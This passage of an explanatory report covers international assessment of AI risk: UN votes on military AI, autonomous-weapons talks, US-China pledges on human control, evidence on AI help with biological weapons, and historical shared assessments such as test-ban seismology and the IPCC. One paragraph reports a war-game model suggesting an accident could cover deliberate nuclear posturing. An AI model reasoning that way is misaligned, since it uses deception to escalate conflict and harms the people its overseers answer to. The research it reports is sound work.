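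Whether AI would also hurry commanders depends on how they use the time it saves. Suppose a minister's staff have 30 minutes to respond to a border clash and need 20 of them to draft options, leaving 10 for debate. With an AI model, they can draft the options in 2 minutes and have 28 left. But if the other side also has a model and now acts within 12 minutes, the crisis moves faster and the staff still have only 10 minutes for debate.

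To test the milder claim, researchers would have to put teams of officers through the same crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without. If 20% of unaided teams and 30% of aided teams chose to escalate, an experiment would need about 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few countries could spare that many experienced officers, whereas a researcher can run 600 simulations with models alone in a few days. Governments have therefore learned more from experiments about what models do by themselves than about the more important question of what officers do with them.

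Allied armed forces could pool their officers for such an experiment. Rivals might at least publish the method, and perhaps the size of the effect, without revealing their war plans.

### Military AI at the United Nations

In 2025 Guterres submitted a report to the General Assembly that collected governments' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, along with existing and emerging proposals for rules. A report of this kind records what states think, or are willing to say in public, so it can't be used to correct a state that is wrong about the danger.

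The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two votes that followed in December 2025. The resolution that set up the informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026 passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The resolution asked governments to share perspectives on the Secretary-General's report and discuss next steps, so a meeting could succeed without producing a common assessment.

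The other resolution demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Yet the first four have promised human control. They may have objected to the resolution's scope, which covers communications as well as the decision to launch, or to its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government plans to automate its arsenal, but it does show that states can agree on a principle and still refuse to let the Assembly define it.

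In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross described the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The negotiations belong to a different forum, where a large majority is not enough to reach an agreement.

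### The autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones don't meet this definition and that some weapons that do meet it contain no AI. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The laws of war already apply, so commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need specific rules.

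Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus. By autumn 2026 their group of experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners urged the treaty's review conference in November to allow one year for negotiating a new protocol. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement.

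The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker result. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said the members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the members have agreed for the first time to work on a text, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming law.

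The talks are mainly about what the law should allow, and governments could finish them without agreeing on how common or dangerous autonomous weapons are. Evidence on that is scarce. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Even the wreckage of a drone may not show whether it waited for an operator's approval.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

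The United States and China have twice reached an understanding at the highest level about human control. The first came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the Chinese government's summary echoed the point. It was unclear whether further talks would follow.

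The second understanding is broader and much less certain. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed the day before that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes. In the same sentence, as quoted by The Straits Times, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A rule covering any military decision would apply to a drone choosing a single vehicle, while a rule covering only major actions might apply only to the start of a campaign.

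| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main public account | White House statement, echoed in a Chinese summary | Bessent's television interview |
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision by AI, or only major actions |
| Method for checking compliance | None announced | None announced |

Trump gave some support to Bessent's account. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, although the White House did not answer questions about the agreement before publication. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. On the same trip, however, the leaders reaffirmed in a written joint declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military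 decisions* (2026).

Other governments can verify that Bessent made the statement and that Trump said something compatible with it, but not what Xi accepted or whether either army has changed its orders. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour, for example, is involved in every decision, but with 45 seconds for each target she may be doing little more than pressing a button.

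The broad reading would also be awkward for the Pentagon, whose head, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The narrow reading is more likely in practice because it would barely affect those plans.

### Building confidence without a treaty

Confidence-building measures are steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to understand without limiting its weapons. For military AI, the easiest would be for the United States and China to publish a common list of actions that always need human approval, along with the rank of the officer who must give it. Neither side could check that the other complied in every case, but soldiers and legislators in each country could hold their own government to the published list.

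An American and a Chinese institute could also run the same simulations. Jensen and colleagues have released their scenarios and the models' answers, so each institute could repeat the experiment, add officers from its own side and compare results with the other. Each would learn which situations the other side's experts consider most dangerous. Both governments might agree to take part because the results would reveal little about the secret systems either army uses.

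Warnings about accidents would be even more valuable, and the two sides could send them through the incident channel announced in September 2026 if they extended it to military systems. In 86% of Payne's games, the accident rule made a move more aggressive than the player had intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. One model then wrote that the accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A government could be tempted to use an accident the same way, so a warning would be more convincing if it came before the sender had gained anything from the mistake and if the forces involved visibly pulled back.

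## Combining the evidence on AI and biological weapons

Public evidence about AI in nuclear crises comes almost entirely from simulations. There is much more evidence about biological weapons: a randomised trial in a real laboratory, developers' own tests, expert forecasts and a finding by the UN Panel. These sources seem at first to contradict each other, and an assessor has to work out whether any of them is wrong. Novices in the trial hardly benefited from AI, yet companies have added safeguards as if the danger were established, and experts expect the risk of a deadly epidemic to rise fivefold if models reach certain skills.

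### The chain from intent to harm

A risk model divides a harm into steps and gives each step a probability. The three probabilities in the blackout example made up a very simple one. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the expected harm from biological attacks in a year is

*N* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *H* is the average number of casualties in a successful attack. *P* is the product of the probabilities of all the steps, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have worked.

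Suppose that groups make five attempts a year and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Step | Without AI | AI doubles the laboratory step | AI multiplies every step by 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Obtain materials | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Do the laboratory work | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Release the agent | 20% | 20% | 28% |
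| Whole chain | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.77% |

Without AI, the expected toll is 5 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year, though nearly every year would have none and a rare one would have thousands. Doubling the laboratory step's chance of success doubles the expected toll to 200. Doubling the chance at any other step would have the same effect, but planning already succeeds half the time, so its chance can at most double, while the laboratory step's could rise tenfold. The last column shows that a little help with every step can add more risk than a lot of help with one.

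The uncertainty in each step also multiplies. Suppose each probability in the first column could be half or twice as large. The chance of a complete attack is then 0.0125% with all four at their lowest and 3.2% with all four at their highest, a 256-fold difference. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out, and a typical range would be about 0.05% to 0.8%. But they probably aren't independent, since an expert who overrates AI at one step is likely to overrate it at the others.

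*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. Analysts choose a scenario and estimate the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step and the damage. They first do this for attackers who use little or no AI. Then they ask experts how much a given AI test score should change each estimate. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them, which produces a range of possible totals instead of a single number.

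The public evidence covers some steps toward a biological attack better than others. Intelligence services are the most likely to know who might attempt one, and the best experiment is limited to laboratory work.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. From June to August 2025, each attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Both groups worked on five standard tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus.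 The assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

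The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

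This benefit does not necessarily multiply from task to task. Multiplying 1.42 across three tasks would give almost 2.9, but the same analysis gives only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks. The group with AI did slightly worse on one of these tasks, for which the models often supplied incorrect information. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial probably makes a novice's work look easier than it really would be, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials. But it may also understate the danger, because a real group could include a trained biologist, take longer than eight weeks and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

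One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a seat on the trial's advisory board. A sceptical government might also object to this, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the trial before it began.

A larger trial would resolve more of the uncertainty. It would need about 1,640 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.2% on the main measure, which is the increase that the 1.4-fold benefit would produce. About 320 per group would be enough to detect a doubling. Such a trial would be expensive for a university but not for a government, and two rival governments could each run half of it using the same design.

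### Why developers call it precaution

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. These plans often set thresholds for adding protections. For instance, OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and its "Critical" level covers one that helps experts create a dangerous new one.

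A company may add protections before it has shown that a model is over the threshold. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying it had not established that the model required them but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent two months later. They call this precaution because adding unnecessary protections does much less harm than adding necessary ones too late. Filters on a harmless model frustrate some biology students by blocking their questions, but if the model is dangerous, people may die while the company waits for proof.

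An assessor learns only a little about the size of the risk from a company's decision to add safeguards. "Meaningful" help has no agreed numerical value, so one company could count a 1.4-fold improvement as meaningful and another could ignore it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that developers define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. If several companies reach the same conclusion using similar tests, their agreement is also weaker confirmation than it seems.

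### Forecasts of an epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The question was about 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

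Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% becomes about 3%, and one of 1.5% becomes about 14%. The difference is large enough to affect a health budget, but nobody can check either figure against experience. At 0.3% a year, such an epidemic would occur about once in 330 years, so several decades without one would prove very little. The category may also include epidemics caused by laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

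Forecasters can at least test themselves on smaller questions. Experts and superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, expecting 12% of the group without AI and 27% of the group with it to complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters came closer than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028.

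They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. In a simple chain, a fivefold improvement in one step would multiply the total by five. One explanation for the difference is that only some of the risk comes from people whom AI would help in this way. If their share of the risk is *s*, then

5*s* + (1 − *s*) = 2, so *s* = 25%.

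Novices may account for only part of the risk, and the rest could come from states, trained scientists or accidents. If novices account for 25%, a 1.4-fold benefit to them would raise the overall risk by only 10%, for example from 0.3% to 0.33%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but the calculation shows that AI could noticeably help novices in the laboratory and still raise the overall risk only slightly.

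### How far the findings conflict

Most of the apparent contradiction disappears once an assessor compares what each group of people studied.

| Evidence | Models | Users | Outcome | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | Mid-2025, without safety filters | Novices | Completing standard tasks | A difference too large to put down to chance |
| Developers' thresholds | A new model before release | Novices or experts, depending on the level | Serious help with a weapon | Tests cannot rule it out |
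| Expert forecasts | Hypothetical models with set skills | Not limited to novices | An epidemic with 100,000 deaths | Informed opinion |
| UN Panel | Systems in the research available by mid-2026 | Non-state actors | A deliberately caused pandemic | Broad agreement among its members |

Hong and colleagues and cautious developers probably seem to disagree mainly because they apply different standards of proof. Hong and colleagues needed strong evidence of an effect to report a significant one, while a cautious developer needs strong evidence that there is no effect before it drops its safeguards. If the true benefit is 1.4-fold, a trial of 153 people will usually fail to detect it and the developer will usually be unable to rule it out, even if the researchers and the developer both do their work properly.

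The threshold for harm also differs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that California's law on frontier models counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths. An attack could kill many times that number and still be too small to count in a forecast about 100,000 deaths.

All of this evidence is compatible with the Panel's finding that the extent of the risk is "poorly understood". For example, the interval around the 1.4-fold estimate includes the possibility of no effect.

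One conflict remains between the forecast and the trial. The experts treated a high score on a laboratory test as a sign of much greater danger. But according to Hong and colleagues, leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting when the trial began. Novices with access to those models still gained little. A novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. An assessor should therefore give less weight to the inference from test scores to real danger, and less to the 1.5% forecast to the extent that it depends on that inference. The trial cannot show that the forecast is wrong for a skilled user, who would notice more of the errors.

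### What a shared number would require

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop on AI risk models with 22 specialists. They found no consensus on the best method, although the EU's code of practice requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling. In cybersecurity, analysts share a catalogue of the steps attackers take. No equivalent exists for biological or chemical weapons, so two governments could divide the same attack into different steps and struggle to compare their results.

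Another weakness is that most current models treat their parameters as independent, even though an AI system that helps with one step will often help with the next. Correcting for this quickly becomes laborious, since a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs to consider and one with 10 has 45. Adding detail can therefore make a result less reliable even though it looks more precise.

Most risk models also cover only a few scenarios. The workshop participants thought many current estimates are lower bounds, because they leave out attacks that nobody has modelled. A lower bound may be enough for comparing protective measures, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI model safe.

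The hardest problem is checking the risk estimate. An insurer can compare a model of flood damage with past floods, but there is no record of AI-enabled pandemics, and governments want the estimate to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. The laboratory trial shows how useful this can be, because it found that forecasters had greatly overestimated how much novices would achieve. Such trials will become harder to run as AI spreads through ordinary research. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on their network, but four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported using them occasionally.

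Few experts understand both biology and AI, so some researchers use AI models to stand in for them. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimate of danger comes from the same kind of system that is being assessed. This would be a particular problem between rivals, since China would be unlikely to accept an American model's estimate of how dangerous American models are.

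Governments that disagree about the total could still agree on which measures would prevent the most deaths. If one government expects five attempts a year in the invented example and another expects 50, their estimates of expected deaths differ tenfold. But if stricter checks by suppliers reduced the chance of obtaining materials from 20% to 5%, both would calculate that the checks prevent three quarters of the deaths. They could then give that measure the same rank among the alternatives, though they might disagree about whether it is worth the cost. Jackson and colleagues likewise regard agreement on the ranking of measures as a good sign even when estimates of damage differ.

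They also propose tiered disclosure, in which governments could publish the general structure of a model and give the detailed scenarios and probabilities only to a trusted technical body. This suits biological weapons well, because a list of the steps at which attackers are most likely to fail would show them where to improve. The participants wanted legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it, and an independent body, separate from government and industry, through which companies could share information.

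### Who could make the assessment

The UN Panel could assess part of this threat, but its mandate excludes the military side. National AI security institutes can test models, and intelligence services can judge intent, but neither represents a wide group of states.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has the most suitable scope. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons and requires them to prevent such activity within their territory. It therefore covers both an army's programme and a terrorist group's laboratory. But it has no inspectorate and no permanent scientific body to advise its members.

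The treaty's members have been negotiating how to strengthen it in a working group that their 2022 review conference set up. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of a series of daily reports on the treaty's meetings, lists scientific developments, confidence-building and transparency among the group's topics. In February 2026, delegates spent most of one day discussing a scientific advisory mechanism (CBW Events, 2026).

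When the group met again in August, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned that a gap could open between these capabilities and governments' ability to prevent their misuse, according to CBW Events (2026). He also reminded delegates that they had only ten working days left. Some were struggling to formally accept text they had already agreed on informally. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that progress was faster the next day but that much remained to be done before the December deadline.

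UN bodies used the session to prepare diplomats for the subject. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the treaty's support unit held two discussions on scientific tools and the design of a lasting advisory mechanism (UNIDIR, 2026). The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) and AI Safety Asia ran a simulation of an outbreak involving AI. Such events can help diplomats understand one another's concerns, but they don't produce an estimate of the risk.

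The Chemical Weapons Convention has stronger institutions than the Biological Weapons Convention. Its organisation in The Hague, the OPCW, employs inspectors and has a Scientific Advisory Board with a temporary working group on AI. In October 2024 the OPCW held a conference in Morocco on AI. If members of the Biological Weapons Convention create an advisory mechanism, they could copy much of this arrangement. The mechanism's scientists would still need test results from the AI security institutes or the developers.

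## Earlier shared assessments between rival states

Rival governments have agreed on facts about dangers before, sometimes while aiming nuclear weapons at each other. A UN committee on radiation, a group of seismologists, nuclear inspectors and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change all produced findings that rival states accepted, at least for a time. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they show what the rivals disagreed about and which disagreements evidence could settle.

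### Fallout and the radiation committee

In March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill, and debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Many people wanted an end to testing, but the nuclear powers found a scientific study easier to accept. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, whose 15 member states included the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union.

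Each member state of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) picks the scientists who represent it. The committee asked governments for measurements of radioactivity in air, soil, food and human bone, which any competent laboratory could repeat in its own country. Its members could therefore agree fairly easily on how much fallout there was. They could not agree on how many people it would kill, because nobody knew whether very small doses cause cancer, so their first report, in 1958, allowed for both possibilities. The Soviet delegation wanted the report to call for an immediate end to testing. The majority left that decision to governments but wrote that ending the contamination would benefit human health.

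In 1963 the three powers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. The committee's figures probably helped, though public anger alone might have been enough.

The committee's caution can also mislead readers. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, it reported more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children, many of them probably caused by the radiation. But it declined to estimate how many deaths small doses would cause across Europe, because the uncertainty was too great. That decision is scientifically defensible, but readers can easily take the lack of an estimate to mean that there would be no deaths.

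### The seismologists' failure of 1958

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, partly because the powers disagreed about whether anyone could detect them. An underground explosion shakes the earth like a small earthquake, so a monitoring system has to tell the two apart. Experts from both blocs had met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how. They had data from one underground nuclear test, an American explosion equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

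The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650. A British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, meant to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, won general support. The remaining events would need inspection. The Soviet estimate was 20 a year, and the American estimate was 100.

In January 1959, American negotiators brought data from newer tests, which suggested that the network would work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. The Soviet side refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the agreed type. A second technical group met late that year and finished with separate American, British and Soviet annexes.

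The American figures were also badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was about zero. One of several errors concerned the link between an earthquake's magnitude *m* and an explosion's yield *Y* in kilotons. Romney apparently used

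*m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*

At magnitude 4.75, which both sides discussed as a limit in 1960, this gives 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave about 10 kilotons for Nevada and only 2.5 for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock carries seismic waves better.

In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported that the blast shook the ground as much as a five-kiloton explosion would in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist, did not accept this because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the report was about right, but Latter had no way to check it.

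### Twenty years of rehearsal

*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that after another expert meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a result. Sweden proposed a standing group, and the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys, India and Japan took part in its early sessions, and China joined later. The group had met formally 32 times by August 1991, according to its *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991).

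Their task was to design a network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse the data. They did not have to decide whether a test ban was wise or whether anyone was cheating. Individual experts wrote papers, and a Norwegian secretary, Frode Ringdal, combined them into reports. The first, in March 1978, proposed that more than 50 observatories routinely send a few basic measurements of each signal and supply full recordings only on request. Then the group tried out its ideas:

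| Trial | Stations | What they sent | Where analysts worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 in 37 countries | Basic measurements | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington |
| 1991 | 60 in 34 countries | Basic measurements and recordings | The same three and Canberra |
| 1995–2000 | 133 in 60 countries by the end | Continuous data from the main stations | Arlington |

The first trial showed that the stations needed more standard equipment. The second showed that the system should have one data centre instead of four. The third trial used a single centre in the United States, which cost $30 million a year according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. Moscow took part even though this centre was in the same county as the Pentagon. The permanent centre was set up in Vienna.

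A separate experiment dealt with the old problem of yields. A treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and some Americans suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. By the later formulas that Richards and Zavales give, a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 log 150 ≈ 6.1

Applying the Nevada formula, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, to that magnitude gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, so a legal test could look like a gross violation. In 1988 each side let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion directly. The two explosions had similar yields, but a Norwegian station recorded magnitude 5.1 for the American one and 6.9 for the Soviet one. A different seismic wave gave a yield consistent with the treaty, and Ringdal and colleagues report that the controversy then ended.

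Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994 under a mandate to take the experts' work into account, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty's monitoring stations later detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. After the Cold War, researchers checked the Norwegian station's records against a set of American and Soviet tests and found that it had registered all of them, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo.

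But the treaty has never entered into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Ringdal and Console both belonged to the group and naturally think well of it, though the detection record supports them. The group's contribution to the treaty is harder to judge. It ran its first trial, with a centre in Moscow, during one of the coldest periods of the Cold War, so scientists could evidently cooperate without friendly relations between their governments, whereas the negotiators needed those relations and had to wait for the Soviet Union to collapse.

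### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

Under the test-ban treaty, member states judge for themselves whether a suspicious signal was a violation, whereas the IAEA's secretariat draws its own conclusions. The agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires members without nuclear weapons to put all their peaceful nuclear material under its safeguards.

The basic method is bookkeeping. A state declares its material, and inspectors weigh it, seal containers and install cameras. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 88 at the end, then

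100 + 20 − 30 − 88 = 2 kilograms

are missing. The error may lie in the scales, and the agency's benchmark for a possible bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium. Governments that distrust each other can check such a sum, but it covers only material that is on the books.

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and accounted for the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The world learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. In June 1991, they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

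The agency's governing board then confirmed that inspectors could ask to visit undeclared sites and could use information from member states, including intelligence. Inspectors began wiping surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium. In 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which states declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors at 24 hours' notice or less. States can still choose whether to accept it.

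The new methods proved useful almost at once. In 1992 chemical analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 7 March 2003, the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The agency was right, but the United States and its allies invaded 13 days later.

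### How governments approve climate findings

The IPCC began in 1988 as a panel of governments. The governments nominate authors, who review published research, and experts and officials comment on the drafts. Delegates then go through the summary line by line with the authors present. Any government can block a sentence, and the authors can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters.

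At a 1995 session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence on human influence on the climate. Delegates spent hours choosing an adjective for that influence and settled on "discernible". In 2021 every member government, including those two, accepted that it was "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. Agreement on this wording took 26 years, but afterwards no member could easily claim that foreign scientists had invented the finding.

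Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) studied whether approval weakens the summaries. They found that government review and approval usually made them longer, by 17% to 53% in recent reports, and that most changes came before the final session. But governments did cut some politically sensitive material. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read. Governments therefore seem to interfere less with the physical science than with comparisons that suggest which countries should pay.

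The panel's record on projections is mixed. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues (2012) found that sea level had been rising by 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the panel's best estimate of 2 millimetres, while temperatures had followed its projections well. The panel's 1990 report projected somewhat too much warming, and its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argue that climate scientists tend to err on the side of "least drama" because they fear looking alarmist. If so, the bias would persist even if governments had no part in the process.

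Governments that approve an IPCC summary aren't obliged to act on it. In October 2018 they approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report. The process is also slow, taking five to seven years to produce a full set of reports.

### Famine on a five-point scale

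Analysts created the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) for Somalia in 2004, and can use it to reach a judgement in weeks. It grades areas from 1 (minimal hunger) to 5 (famine). Analysts classify an area as in famine only if at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and hunger and related disease kill at least two people in every 10,000 each day, or at least 100 a day in a city of 500,000.

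Country teams usually include government officials as well as UN agencies and charities, and independent experts review the most serious findings. The scale lets donors compare Sudan with Yemen, and governments know in advance what each grade means. Governments have still rejected the results. Ethiopia disputed a finding on Tigray in 2021, and Sudan suspended its participation in December 2024, just before experts reported famine in five areas. War also keeps analysts away from the places where people are most likely to be starving.

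### Conditions that recur

| Case | What experts measured | Could rivals collect their own data? | Trials before political agreement | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation committee | Radioactivity | Yes | No | Levels and effects of radiation |
| Test-ban talks, 1958–60 | Seismic magnitude, poorly calibrated | Hardly | No | How to detect tests |
| Test-ban experts, from 1976 | Seismic magnitude | Yes | Three | How to detect tests |
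| Safeguards before 1991 | Kilograms of material | Only outside the official system | No | Is declared material missing? |
| Climate panel | Temperature, gases, sea level | Yes | No | Very broad |
| Food classification | Hunger, malnutrition, deaths | Often not in wartime | No | How bad is it here? |

Every case, including the failures, had a measurable quantity, so having one is not enough for success. The successes differed from the failures most clearly in whether the rivals could collect their own data. The two attempts to monitor a test ban are the most useful comparison, because the question and the main rivals were the same. Data and trials had changed by the second attempt, but so had computers and, eventually, Soviet politics, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data and trials.

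Having a narrow question helped the seismologists. The nuclear inspectors also had a narrow question and answered it correctly, but it led them to miss Iraq's work on a bomb nearby. The climate panel has succeeded with a very broad question, although this has made its work slower.

### Testing the conditions against AI

Many things about AI can be measured, such as chips, operations and test scores, but none of these directly measures danger. Seismic magnitude didn't directly measure explosive power either, until scientists calibrated it. The laboratory trial with novices calibrated written biology tests in a similar way. American and Chinese institutes could calibrate their cyber tests by running both sets on the same open-weight model and then on the same guarded network. They would have to keep repeating the calibration because models, unlike rock, change every few months.

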